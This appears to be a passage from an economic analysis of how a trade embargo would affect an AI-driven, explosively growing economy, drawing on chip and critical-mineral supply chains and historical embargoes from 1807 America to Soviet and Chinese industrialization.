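These scenarios are a poor match for an embargo against one leader. In the blockade, every country loses Taiwan's chips and shares the remaining supply. In an embargo, Taiwan would keep producing chips, but the isolated country could not import any from Taiwan or elsewhere. If that country were the United States, its loss would depend on how many chips its own plants could make. Bloomberg's figure for the United States also leaves out the magnets and critical minerals that China would probably stop selling in a war.

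A gradual embargo might do only about half the damage in the American war scenario, because firms could build up stocks and reserve scarce chips for the most valuable uses. That share is a guess, but Bloomberg acknowledges that stockpiling could reduce the damage.

An explosively growing economy would be more exposed than today's. The industries that use chips directly now produce 5.3% of world output. In the fast-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, machinery, vehicles, electronics and robots make up about 31% of output, compared with 4% in the United States now. If production in those industries fell by 65%, as in the war scenario, the direct loss would be about a fifth of all output, and the economy would lose most of the new equipment it needed to grow.

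### How long replacement takes

The time needed to replace an import varies widely, and the figures below start from different points.

| What a country has to build | Time under present conditions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | 1 to 2 years, or about 6 months at best |
| Data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| Chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years |
| New mine | Often more than 10 years from discovery |
| EUV lithography industry | More than 10 years from first prototype, the only time anyone has done it |

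Sytsma collects the ranges for chip plants and data centres from engineering and construction timelines. These ranges are for firms that can order equipment from abroad, so they don't apply to a country that first has to learn to make lithography machines. ASML delivered prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers first used the technology for mass production in about 2019. Unlike ASML, an imitator would know that the approach works, but it would also have to replace the German firms that supply the mirrors and lasers.

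Gallium should be much quicker to replace, because it does not need its own mine. Producers recover it when they process aluminium and zinc ores, much as they recover germanium from zinc and coal. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* finds that the G7 countries could recover significant quantities relative to demand. But higher gallium prices alone don't lead anyone to refine more aluminium, so the amount of ore a country's smelters process limits how much gallium it can recover.

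Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Outside China, production from existing plants and their planned expansions would meet about half of the 2035 demand for mined magnet rare earths, a quarter of the demand for refined ones and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. The shares are low mostly because of a lack of investment. The IEA estimates that a full supply chain would cost about $60 billion over ten years, which a large country under embargo could easily afford. But some of the processing equipment has very few makers outside China, and buyers can wait several years for it.

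Money has not been the main obstacle in chips either. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion of investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. The investment figure is now out of date because chip demand has grown so much. The price increase would hardly affect an explosive economy, since a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing still left Binder's growth rate at 0.46. Since 2021 the United States has spent heavily to attract chip plants and now has advanced ones, but they still print chips using Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist.

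Slow construction alone would not prevent explosive growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that reinvests everything still grows 58% a year (a continuous rate of 0.46) when new buildings take an average of two years to finish and new equipment takes six months. But a country cannot start construction if it lacks even one essential machine.

A country missing several imports can develop replacements for them at the same time, so the slowest one determines the delay. The times add up only when one step needs the product of another. For example, China would need working EUV machines before it could equip a chip plant with them, and the plant's first chips would probably have many defects. An isolated United States could develop gallium recovery, magnets and photoresists in parallel, and would already have some EUV machines in place.

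### Whether advanced AI would shorten these times

AI could speed up replacement by designing thousands of versions of a missing part, working through every relevant patent and manual, and directing engineers or robots as they took a foreign machine apart. It could also redesign products to avoid the scarce material. Robots could work around the clock, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests they might cut the time it takes to build a factory to between three and six months.

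However, much of the missing knowledge is not written down. According to the IEA, countries outside China lack some of the data on how rare earths separate, the methods for leaching them from clay, and the practical experience needed to make magnets to industrial standards. Workers in China learned these things by running plants. An AI system elsewhere would have to direct its own experiments to learn them, and faster reasoning does little to speed up a chemical reaction or a durability test.

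Suppose replacing an import now takes six years: two for design, one for permits, one and a half for construction and equipment, and one and a half for six rounds of testing. Each round takes three months, roughly the time an advanced chip spends in the factory. If AI makes design ten times faster, the government waives the permits and robots halve the construction time, the total falls to just under two and a half years. Making design instantaneous would save only another ten weeks. Further gains would have to come from cutting the number of testing rounds, perhaps by having AI learn more from each round or run many variants at once.

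These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that AI would help most where paperwork, engineering labour and poor coordination cause the delay, as they do in many mines, refineries and data centres. It would help less with lithography, where thousands of precise parts have to work together and many of the machines that make those parts are also foreign. A government under embargo could also remove some legal obstacles by ignoring patents. For example, firms avoid one important magnet-making technique because other companies hold many patents on it.

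Having a working example to copy also helps. EUV machines already operate in the United States, so American engineers could study them after an embargo. Chinese engineers would have to work mostly from documents, spare parts and former employees of foreign firms. China has the advantage in magnets because its engineers have the working factories.

Evidence from recent shortages is mildly encouraging, though most of it concerns partial shortages. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar, 2026) finds that the United States coped well with China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, partly through recycling and domestic production. But the US also turned to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada, and a total embargo would cut off those suppliers too.

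### Chips already in place

An embargo would stop deliveries of new chips, but the leader's AI systems would keep running on the chips already in its data centres, and better software could let those chips do more work. Sytsma cites an estimate that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the amount of computing every six months. At that pace, a country that lost a tenth of its chips to wear in a year would still end the year with about 3.6 times as much effective computing as it started with. The pace would probably slow, because researchers need chips to test new methods, and past progress came while the number of chips was growing quickly.

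Hardware would expand much more slowly than under open trade. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing, and a tenth of its stock wears out each year. Without new lithography machines, its plants' output stays at 30 units a year. After five years the country has 179 units, and it can never have more than 300, because at that level wear cancels new production. A stock growing at 0.59 a year would reach about 1,900 units in the same five years. With no plants, the country would be down to 61.

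Its chip plants would also need a steady supply of foreign goods. Photoresists spoil in storage, and lithography machines need spare parts and specialist maintenance. Chip users hold small inventories, which run out within weeks in Bloomberg's blockade scenario. A government could buy larger stocks, but advanced chips are expensive and lose value quickly as newer models appear, so stockpiling enough for a long cutoff would cost far more than stockpiling gallium or dysprosium.

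Existing chips could run plenty of AI researchers to work on the missing machines, but every additional robot, vehicle and machine tool needs new chips. Many of these can be older types. Battery-electric cars, for example, mostly use chips that many countries can make, and China has about 32% of the world's capacity for such chips. China might therefore find it easier to build robots than to supply enough advanced computing to run them. The United States has more advanced computing but few magnets, so it might find building the robots harder than running them.

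## Historical embargoes and blockades

Trade models estimate the economic cost of isolation from how buyers react to ordinary price changes. A few economies have lost most of their trade, and their experience is a more direct test.

The most useful cases are sudden breaks in trade that governments imposed for political reasons. Countries often trade little because they are poor, at war or badly governed, so comparing closed economies with open ones confuses the effects of isolation with its causes. But when a government keeps merchant ships in port over a quarrel with a foreign navy, the state of the economy has little to do with the decision.

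However, none of these economies could manufacture workers. They grew by a few percent a year at most, and the estimates mainly concern losses in the level of output, not in its growth rate. AGI might find substitutes for imports faster than these countries did, which would make the historical cases too pessimistic. The cases might also be too optimistic, because none of these countries had to replace anything as hard to make as a lithography machine.

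### The American embargo of 1807–09

In December 1807, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States. President Thomas Jefferson hoped to make Britain stop seizing American ships and sailors during its war with France. As Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, shows, the embargo brought the country close to autarky for 14 months. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808, and imports for domestic use fell from $85 million to $45 million. (The official trade year began in October, so the 1808 figures include almost three months of open trade.)

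The prices of the main exports (cotton, flour, tobacco and rice) fell by about 27% within six months. Import prices rose by about a third, but not until the autumn of 1808, because Congress let ships that had wintered in British ports come home with their cargo.

Irwin estimates the embargo's cost by revaluing the trade of 1807 at these embargo prices. That year's imports would have cost $113 million instead of $85 million, while the exports and shipping services that paid for them would have earned $66 million instead of $91 million. Americans would have needed another $47 million, the gap between the $113 million and the $66 million, to keep consuming exactly as before. Irwin subtracts about $9 million for customs revenue and foreign credit, and just under $5 million because people could buy and produce different goods. That leaves $33 million, or 4.9% of output. Other assumptions about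 substitution give 4.2 to 5.5%.

Exports and shipping had made up about 13% of output, so the cost was well under half of that share. But the country had little time to replace what it lost. Workshops in Philadelphia made more cloth, glass and chemicals, but an index of American industrial output fell by 17% in 1808. Export-dependent industries such as shipbuilding and flour milling accounted for the whole fall, while industries that competed with imports barely grew. The index leaves out small workshops, where output may have risen. Nearly half of imports were goods such as sugar, coffee and tea, which East Coast producers could not easily supply at any price.

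The embargo ended because voters and merchants turned against it. The House of Representatives had approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. A country that others isolate cannot vote to end its isolation. Britain blockaded most of the American coast in 1814, and O'Rourke (2006) finds in *War and Welfare* that American losses peaked that year, not during the embargo in 1808.

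### Japan's opening in reverse

Japan traded almost nothing for more than 200 years, until Western powers forced it to open its ports in 1859. Within a few years it had virtually free trade. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used this change to estimate how much richer Japan's closed economy would have been with trade.

One estimate of Japan's gain from trade uses the goods it imported and exported between 1868 and 1875, with quantities scaled down to the size of the 1851–53 economy and valued at the prices of those years. At those prices, the imports were worth 0.22 gold ryō per person more than the exports, when output per person was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō. The gain was therefore at most 8 to 9% of GDP. This is an upper limit because the calculation ignores any output Japan lost by moving workers from cotton into silk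 and tea.

In reverse, the estimate suggests that Japan would eventually have lost about 8% of its income if it had closed again. The loss would probably have been larger at first, because the closed economy of the 1850s had had two centuries to adapt to isolation. By the early 1870s, Japan was exporting over 90% of its tea and had more than doubled its output of raw silk. If its ports had closed suddenly, much of that capacity would have been useless.

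The estimate also leaves out slower growth, which was probably Japan's largest loss from isolation. Output per person had grown by perhaps 0.15 to 0.4% a year under isolation, but it grew by about 1.5% a year later in the century, after Japan had imported Western machines and methods. Over fifty years, growth of 1.5% instead of 0.4% makes output per person about 70% higher. Political reform explains some of that gap, so the 70% does not measure what trade was worth. But Bernhofen and Brown, who chose years before the new technology arrived, also think such lasting effects are probably much larger than the 8 to 9% they measured.

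For Japan, then, isolation was mostly a growth-rate loss caused by missing foreign techniques, which would matter less to a leader in AI.

### The Gaza blockade of 2007–10

Israel and Egypt closed their borders with the Gaza Strip in September 2007, after the Islamist movement Hamas took power there, and eased the blockade substantially in June 2010. Gaza had about 1.35 million people, and imports had made up 36% of its spending. By 2009, its exports had fallen from about $53 million a year to $0.6 million. Its imports other than energy had fallen by about three-quarters, though electricity and most fuel still came in.

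*When trade stops* (Etkes and Zimring, 2014) compared households in Gaza with similar households in the West Bank, the other Palestinian territory, which Israel and Egypt did not blockade. Prices and consumption had moved similarly in both places until 2007. By 2009, the average household in Gaza would have needed an extra 14 to 27% of its earlier spending to live as well as it would have in the West Bank. The 27% figure assumes that households could not switch to cheaper goods. Allowing for some switching gives 21 to 23%.

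The Gaza blockade is a rare chance to check the trade models. The standard formula predicts a loss of at most 10% for Gaza, and Ossa's many-industry version predicts up to 24%. Etkes and Zimring don't think their result refutes the standard formula, because the formula describes an economy that has finished adjusting, and Gaza's had not. The long-run loss could have been smaller, because Gaza had too little time to build replacements, or larger, because it still had imported machinery and perhaps some old stocks of materials.

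Real output per worker in Gaza's manufacturing sector fell by 36%, compared with less than 1% in services, and manufacturing lost a third of its jobs. Firms that competed with imports shrank along with exporters, because they needed foreign inputs just as much. In many trade models, such firms gain when the border closes.

An economy growing explosively would consist largely of industries like these. In the earlier example of equipment that reproduces itself, a 36% fall in productivity would cut growth from 0.59 to 0.34, or about 41% a year. If people consumed half of net output, it would be only about 19% a year. (A large country makes many more of its own inputs than Gaza does, so its factories would probably lose less.)

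Gaza also cut investment by 80%, which freed about as many resources as it had lost through the fall in net imports. An ordinary economy can get by this way for a few years on its existing machines, but an economy that grows by building machines cannot cut investment without cutting its growth.

Output per person began to recover as the blockade eased, but many restrictions remained. Gaza's economy grew by only 4.8% in total between 2007 and 2018 while its population grew by more than 40%, according to UN figures reported in the Taipei Times (2020), so output per person fell by at least a quarter. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reports that poverty rose from 40% in 2007 to 56% in 2017. Gaza also went through three rounds of war in those years, so we can't tell how much of this the closure caused. Still, we see no sign that Gaza was able to replace what it had lost when it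 had more time.

### An industry that grew behind a blockade

Isolation can help a particular industry. The best evidence comes from Napoleon's Continental Blockade, which in 1806 banned British goods from the European continent in an attempt to ruin British trade. Smugglers evaded it mainly through southern Europe, where the British navy was strong. British goods had to take a long detour to reach northern France, while routes to southern France changed much less.

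*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) used this accident to study mechanized cotton spinning, one of the most innovative industries of the time. British mills were far ahead, and French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. Juhász used shipping records to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars. The average distance, with sea travel converted to its land equivalent, rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász then compared the change in distance with the change in the number of spindles, the parts that twist the thread, in 88 departments between 1803 and 1812.

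Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, and the departments that had become hardest for British goods to reach expanded most. A department at the 75th percentile of protection gained more spindles than one at the 25th percentile, by about as much as the average department's whole capacity in 1812. Comparing departments within one country rules out explanations that affected all of France equally, such as the general spread of the technology.

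The effect outlasted the wars. For every extra spindle that protection had given a department by 1812, the department had about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018), finds that protected regions also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century.

French spinners succeeded even though Britain banned exports of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, a policy much like today's controls on chipmaking equipment. They had blueprints, and English mechanics had been building machines in France since the 1780s. The machines were also cheap, and most firms still worked them by hand. French spinners lacked practice, which they could get only by running mills, but they could not sell enough yarn until the blockade removed the British competitors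 who undercut them. France would not have learned to spin through higher prices alone if its engineers had been unable to build the machines.

France as a whole became poorer. O'Rourke estimates that disrupted trade cost the French economy about 3 to 4% of its income each year between 1807 and 1814. Cotton spinning stagnated in much of the south, where some modern mills went bankrupt, and no other French textile industry flourished. The protected mills also drew workers away from other production. Raw cotton became more expensive everywhere because it still had to come by sea. Europe could spin more yarn when British supplies stopped, but it could not grow pepper or cotton. In France, the price of sugar relative to textiles rose to more than double its usual level, and even the 40 beet-sugar factories founded after 1811 did not end the scarcity.

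Juhász told the American Economic Association (2018) that the case for protecting young industries applies only to countries "not at the technology frontier". An AI leader would be at the frontier in AI but behind it in much of what it used to import. An embargo might therefore help American magnet makers or Chinese lithography firms grow, as the blockade helped the French cotton industry, if they could get started at all.

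### Losing one essential input

Germany has twice lost an input that many people thought it could not do without. When the First World War began in 1914, the British navy cut it off from Chilean nitrate, the raw material for explosives and much of its fertilizer. Germany could keep fighting largely because its chemists already knew how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber had demonstrated the process in 1909, and the chemical company BASF had opened a factory in 1913. Within about a year of the war's start, BASF was also turning ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, and it opened a much bigger plant in 1917. But the army took most of the supply, and farmers went short of fertilizer.

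Germany had taken four years, all in peacetime, to get from a laboratory demonstration to a working factory. Expanding production then took only months. If the blockade had begun in 1909, German industry would have had to develop the process and build the first factory while its stocks ran down.

The other case is Russian gas. In 2021, Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that losing all Russian energy would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3%. The forecast caused an uproar. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12%, and the head of BASF warned that a cutoff could destroy the economy.

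Russia began to cut gas supplies sharply in June 2022 and stopped its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the forecasts with what happened. German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output fell by up to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass, but total industrial output declined only slightly. Manufacturers could often import materials that take a lot of gas to make instead of buying them from German suppliers.

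Moll and colleagues explain why a little flexibility helped so much. If production needs gas in a fixed proportion, 20% less gas means 20% less output. With an elasticity of substitution of just 0.05, the loss is 2.7%. Their figures imply that gas makes up about 1% of costs, which gives

output = (0.01·g^(−19) + 0.99)^(−1/19)

where g is the gas still available as a share of the original supply and output starts at 1. The same kind of formula also gives the losses from larger cuts, which Germany never had to face.

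| Cut in gas use | Loss if the elasticity is 0 | If it is 0.05 | If it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 55% | 55% | 43% | 5% |

The last row shows the effect if Germany had lost all its Russian gas and found no other supplier. At an elasticity of 0.05, the loss rises from under 3% to 43%. Elasticities are probably higher when firms have more time, so the 43% is an illustration and not an estimate. Germany avoided this loss because it could buy gas from the rest of the world, including American liquefied gas that came through Dutch ports. A country under a general embargo would lose the gas, the replacement gas and the imported chemicals at the same time.

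The forecast did well, but it's hard to say how well, because nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas and Moll and Schularick were judging their own prediction. The economist François Geerolf had argued in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* (2023) that the method was strongly biased towards small effects. The whole energy crisis, including high prices and the physical shortage, may have cost closer to 4% of GDP in one year, which is still far below the most alarming predictions.

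Critics also say that Germany coped only because Russia kept selling gas until the summer, which gave Germany time to fill its gas storage. Moll and colleagues calculate that, with the same consumption, a cutoff in March would have left storage about 25% full at the end of the following winter, instead of 65%.

Buying energy on the world market left Germany exposed to foreign wars. After the war with Iran damaged oil and gas facilities in 2026, German research institutes cut their growth forecast for the year by 0.6 percentage points, to 0.6%, according to Clean Energy Wire (2026). They blamed energy prices, American tariffs and general uncertainty.

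### Russia and the statistics of sanctions

Western governments imposed broad sanctions on Russia. They froze much of its central bank's reserves and banned exports of chips, machinery and aircraft parts. Early forecasts were that Russian output would fall by 8% or more in 2022, but it fell by only 1 to 2%. Output then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, as the government spent heavily on the war. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025 amid high interest rates and a shortage of workers.

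Russia was never close to autarky. China and India bought much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted, China sold Russia cars and electronics, and Western goods arrived through countries such as Turkey and Kazakhstan. The growth figures also count tanks and shells as output, so they show that factories stayed busy but are a poor measure of living standards or new technology. Russia's resilience is therefore weak evidence that a country could grow without trade, and better evidence that an embargo mostly reroutes trade when a large industrial economy refuses to join it.

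Statisticians have tried to estimate the average cost of such measures by comparing many countries, but governments rarely impose sanctions at random. The target is often at war, in a financial crisis or in the middle of a coup, and its economy might have shrunk anyway. A simple comparison of sanctioned countries with others can therefore overstate the damage sanctions do. It can also understate the damage if governments avoid sanctioning countries whose collapse would hurt them too.

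One remedy is to study a trade disruption whose cause was unrelated to the countries it affected. The Suez Canal closed from 1967 to 1975, which lengthened some countries' sea routes much more than others'. Etkes and Zimring cite work by the economist James Feyrer, who used the closure to show that trade has a substantial effect on income, but they caution that such modest changes are weak evidence about the effects of losing trade altogether. Another approach is to estimate separately how much a war reduced trade and how much trade affects income. O'Rourke reports that the economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor did this for 1870 to 1997. They found that lost trade in the First World War cost the warring countries the equivalent of 2.7% of GDP every year forever, and neutral countries 2.1%.

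Averages like these hide differences between countries that matter for a leading AI country. The three countries O'Rourke studied all lost trade in the same wars, yet their yearly losses ranged from under 2% to about 6%. No sample of sanctioned countries includes one that led the world in the most important technology of its time.

### What still got through

Some goods still crossed the border in all of these cases. American ships still entered British ports in 1808, though their tonnage fell by 80%. During the Continental Blockade, British merchants kept stocks in Malta, Gibraltar and the North Sea island of Helgoland, and their exports to the Mediterranean quadrupled while those to northern Europe fell by two-thirds. Smugglers in Gaza dug hundreds of tunnels to Egypt, though these were a poor substitute for the 10,000 trucks that used to arrive each month. Complete autarky would therefore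 probably have caused larger losses than those measured.

| | Trade before the break | What still got through | Estimated loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1807–09 | 13% of output | About half of imports in the first trade year | 4 to 5.5% |
| France, 1807–14 | 7% of output | About half of imports | 3 to 4% a year |
| Britain, 1807–14 | 16% of output | Almost all trade | 1.7 to 1.8% a year |
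| Gaza, 2007–10 | Imports were 36% of spending | A quarter of imports other than energy | 14 to 27% |
| Japan before 1859 | Almost none | Almost nothing | At most 8 to 9% (gain from opening) |

Britain traded more than France for its size but lost less, because its navy kept the sea routes open. Its imports became 12% more expensive relative to its exports, compared with 49% for the United States and 61% for France. Gaza lost the most because it is a small territory that makes few kinds of goods and had imported so much. The United States and China today are much closer to the large economies in the table than to Gaza.

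These cases show no clear effect from the length of isolation. America lost about 5% in little more than a year, and Japan lost at most 8 or 9% after two centuries, but the two economies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much. Losses of this size would again delay an explosively growing leader by at most a little more than a year, if its growth rate didn't fall.

Whether explosive growth survived an embargo would depend on which inputs the leader lost and could not smuggle. Traders could carry cotton yarn over the Pyrenees, and chips or magnets are even easier to hide. Lithography machines are much harder to smuggle because they need spare parts and specialists to maintain them. Smuggling would also have to grow as fast as the economy to keep up with demand.

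## The growth records of open and closed economies

Growth over several decades is better evidence than embargoes on whether a country needs trade to keep growing fast. Embargoes mostly show how much output a country loses when trade stops suddenly.

### Thirteen fast-growing economies

The best-known evidence that fast growth needs trade comes from the Growth Commission, a panel led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence. In 2008 it reported on the economies that had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or longer since the Second World War. There were 13, according to *Everything old is new again* (2008), a critical review by the Bretton Woods Project. Nine were in East Asia: Japan, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. The other four were Oman, Malta, Brazil and Botswana. The Commission concluded that all 13 had made full use of the world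 economy.

The open economies that grew fast relied on the rest of the world for technology, markets and equipment. A poor country could adopt in a few years techniques that richer countries had taken decades to develop. Its factories could keep expanding without flooding a small home market because they could sell to the whole world. Export earnings paid for machines that the country could not yet build.

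The Bretton Woods Project points out that the Commission studied only these 13 economies. That would seriously weaken a claim that trade is enough for fast growth, because many open economies have grown slowly. It matters less for the claim that fast growth requires trade, which can be tested by checking whether any fast-growing economy was closed.

None of the Commission's fast-growing economies was fully closed, but Brazil and China came closer than its conclusion suggests. Brazil grew fast from 1950 to 1980 behind high tariffs, and its factories sold mainly to Brazilians, though it still imported machinery and foreign car makers built many of its plants. The Commission counted China's fast growth from 1961, when the country was just emerging from a famine, but China did not begin to open until 1978.

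Later cases of fast growth also fit the pattern, and no closed economy has joined the list. Cambodia grew by more than 7% a year for two decades before the pandemic, largely by making clothes for export. Ethiopia's official growth rate was even higher for about 15 years. It exported little but borrowed abroad to import equipment.

However, growth of 7% a year is far from explosive. It takes 25 years to make an economy 5.4 times as large, while growth of 30% a year would take six and a half. All 13 economies also started well behind the richest countries, except perhaps in a few industries. They may have needed trade because they were catching up, which requires learning from more advanced countries.

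### What opening to trade adds

Economists have also compared each country's growth before and after it opened to trade. Wacziarg and Welch (2008), in *Trade Liberalization and Growth*, dated the trade reforms of many countries between 1950 and 1998. After opening, the countries grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster. Over ten years, that makes a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

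The effect of opening to trade is hard to isolate because governments rarely do it without changing other policies. Many of these reforms came after a debt crisis or a bout of high inflation, together with privatisation, a new exchange rate and a budget that lenders could accept. Growth might have recovered without freer trade. The usual definition of openness also mixes trade policy with economic management, because it treats a large black market for currency as a sign of a closed economy when it is also a sign of bad management. In *Openness and Growth*, Rodríguez (2007) disputes the evidence from an earlier version of Wacziarg and Welch's work and from similar studies.

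*Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin, 2025) reviews newer research designed to address these objections, including regressions that follow growth within each country, studies of how cheaper imports affect firms' productivity, and comparisons using synthetic controls. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of countries that did not reform, chosen so that its earlier growth matches that of the country that did. Any gap in growth after the reform is an estimate of the reform's effect. Irwin finds that trade reforms raise growth on average in all three kinds of research. However, a synthetic control can't separate the effect of lower tariffs from that of a privatisation programme that began in the same year.

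The studies do not show how an effect of 1.5 percentage points would scale to an economy growing at 30%. If isolation subtracted 1.5 points, growth would fall to 28.5%, which would hardly matter. But the loss could instead be proportional. If a typical reformer went from 3% growth to 4.5%, closing its borders again would cut its growth by a third, and a cut of a third would take the AI economy from 30% to 20%. The countries studied had high tariffs or import licences before they reformed, but nearly all of them already bought foreign machines and fuel. Losing those as well could do much more damage.

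### Soviet industrialization

The Soviet Union is the main counterexample to the view that fast growth needs open trade. In 1928, Stalin's First Five-Year Plan put the state in charge of building heavy industry, and by the mid-1930s the country traded very little. Output per person still rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, or about 5% a year, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). Total output grew somewhat faster because the population also grew.

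Some industries grew much faster than the economy as a whole:

| | Increase from 1928 to 1940 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1.8 times | 5% |
| Pig iron | 4.5 times | 13% |
| Electricity | 9 times | 20% |
| Machine tools | 20 times | 28% |

The Soviet machine tool industry, which made the machines that make other machines, grew by nearly 30% a year for twelve years. It grew this fast because it started very small and the state gave it workers and metal that other industries would have used. Binder's model of an automated economy shows the same pattern in its first years, when machinery output grows very fast and electricity grows more slowly. The rest of the Soviet economy never grew as fast as the machine tool industry had.

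Economists disagree about how good the Soviet Union's overall growth record was. Robert Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, ranks it just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century, and credits planning with high investment and rapid growth. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2017), in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, find that productivity performed significantly worse after 1928, both on farms and elsewhere, and that industry grew mainly because the state removed barriers that had kept workers out of it. Agriculture's share of the labour force fell from 74% to 54% in twelve years. A country can move its peasants into factories only once, a limit that an economy with AGI would not face because it could keep adding workers.

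#### Imported machines and foreign engineers

The Soviet Union became less dependent on trade only after a burst of imports. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) describes how foreign engineers designed several hundred Soviet industrial projects between 1928 and 1934, supervised their construction and supplied the most advanced equipment. Thousands of Soviet specialists trained in the United States or with American experts at home. Help from American firms was worth about $250 million, or 1.2% of Soviet GDP in 1928.

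Foreign workers and equipment greatly raised productivity in at least one Soviet industry. Between 1931 and 1933, more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish descent went to work in Soviet Karelia, a timber-exporting region on the Finnish border. They brought tractors and saws and taught local workers to use them. Markevich and Santavirta compared enterprises in the places where the foreigners settled with enterprises elsewhere, including some in a neighbouring region that received none. Output per worker had followed similar trends in both groups before the foreigners arrived. Afterwards it rose by about 60% more in the wood-processing enterprises that received them. The gain lasted at least until 1938, although by then many of the foreigners had gone home and others had been victims of Stalin's purges.

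The gains were larger where local workers were better educated and where they spoke a language close to Finnish. Soviet factories also began to copy the equipment the newcomers had brought. The "Stalinetz" was a copy of an American Caterpillar tractor, and by 1934 a factory in Karelia's capital was making the Canadian axe.

Machinery imports were larger still. In *Russia's Economic Growth*, a boastful account of the First Five-Year Plan's success, the Soviet minister for foreign trade, Arkady Rozengol'ts (1934), gave the official figures. By his account, the Soviet Union bought 17% of the machinery exported by nine of the largest exporting countries in 1928–29, and between 45 and 50% in 1932. The Depression inflated the later share by cutting other countries' purchases. About 62% of the lathes and similar machines that Soviet workshops installed during the plan were foreign.

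Soviet spending on foreign equipment then fell from over 600 million rubles in 1931 to 270 million in 1932 and about 60 million in 1933. The country had spent more than 225 million rubles on foreign tractors but only 75 to 80 million on equipping its own tractor factories, after which it almost stopped importing tractors. "There is not a machine we cannot manufacture," Rozengol'ts wrote. This was surely an exaggeration, but industry kept growing through the mid-1930s.

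This looks like the gradual withdrawal that Davidson imagines for an AI leader, in which the leader imports machines that make later imports unnecessary. Rozengol'ts presented it as a plan, but Dohan (1976), in *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934*, argues that events outside the planners' control caused an unforeseen collapse of trade. Many Soviet economists had expected total imports to rise, but the Depression lowered the prices of Soviet exports, other countries restricted those exports, and short-term debts fell due. The United States temporarily banned several Soviet goods, including lumber and manganese, in 1930 and 1931.

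If Dohan is right, the Soviet record is closer to an embargo than it first appears, which makes it more encouraging for a leading AI country cut off from trade. The Soviet Union lost most of its imports without planning to, and kept industrializing. But it lost them after several years in which it could buy almost any machine in the world. If an embargo had begun in 1928, the country would not yet have had the tractor factories, the power-station turbines or the engineers who knew how to run them.

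#### The human cost

The state paid for much of the equipment by exporting grain, and kept exporting it during the famine of 1932–33, which killed several million people. It forced peasants onto collective farms and sent many of those who resisted to labour camps or remote settlements. Prisoners dug canals and felled timber. Cheremukhin and colleagues say it is generally agreed that the costs were large, and that the disagreement is mainly over the benefits.

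It is less clear whether living standards rose. The usual view is that consumption per person fell in the 1930s. Allen's *The Standard of Living in the Soviet Union, 1928–1940* estimates that it rose by 27% between 1928 and 1937, but only for people who lived in cities or moved to them. Even on that estimate, consumption grew much more slowly than output because the state invested so much. An explosive economy would also have to invest a very large share of its output, and the Soviet case shows how brutally a government can enforce this. It would not have to repeat the famine, because robots do not need food and people could consume more each year even as their share of output fell.

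### China's Soviet factories

The United States banned nearly all trade with China during the Korean War, and American allies refused to sell it many strategic goods. But the Soviet Union supplied China's industry in the 1950s and agreed to help build the "156 Projects", clusters of heavy-industry plants copied from Soviet ones. The projects cost the equivalent of 45% of China's 1949 GDP.

Some plants that were supposed to receive both machines and training did not get both, because many projects were delayed and the Soviet Union abruptly ended its aid when it broke with China in 1960. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) compares steel plants that by 1960 had received Soviet machines and training, only machines, or neither. The plants had been similar beforehand, so later differences probably reflect what each had received.

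For about six years, plants that received only machines did better than plants that received neither machines nor training. Their advantage then faded and was no longer measurable after 20 years. Plants that received both pulled further ahead, with output and productivity around 20% higher than at the machines-only plants after 20 years and roughly 50% higher after 40.

The training mattered most when China was almost closed. In the 1960s and 1970s, only the plants that had received training raised their output of high-quality steel, developed new processes and replaced their ageing Soviet equipment with more modern machinery. Their suppliers and customers improved as well. After 1978, the trained plants exported more than the plants that had received only machines, and relied much less on Western equipment.

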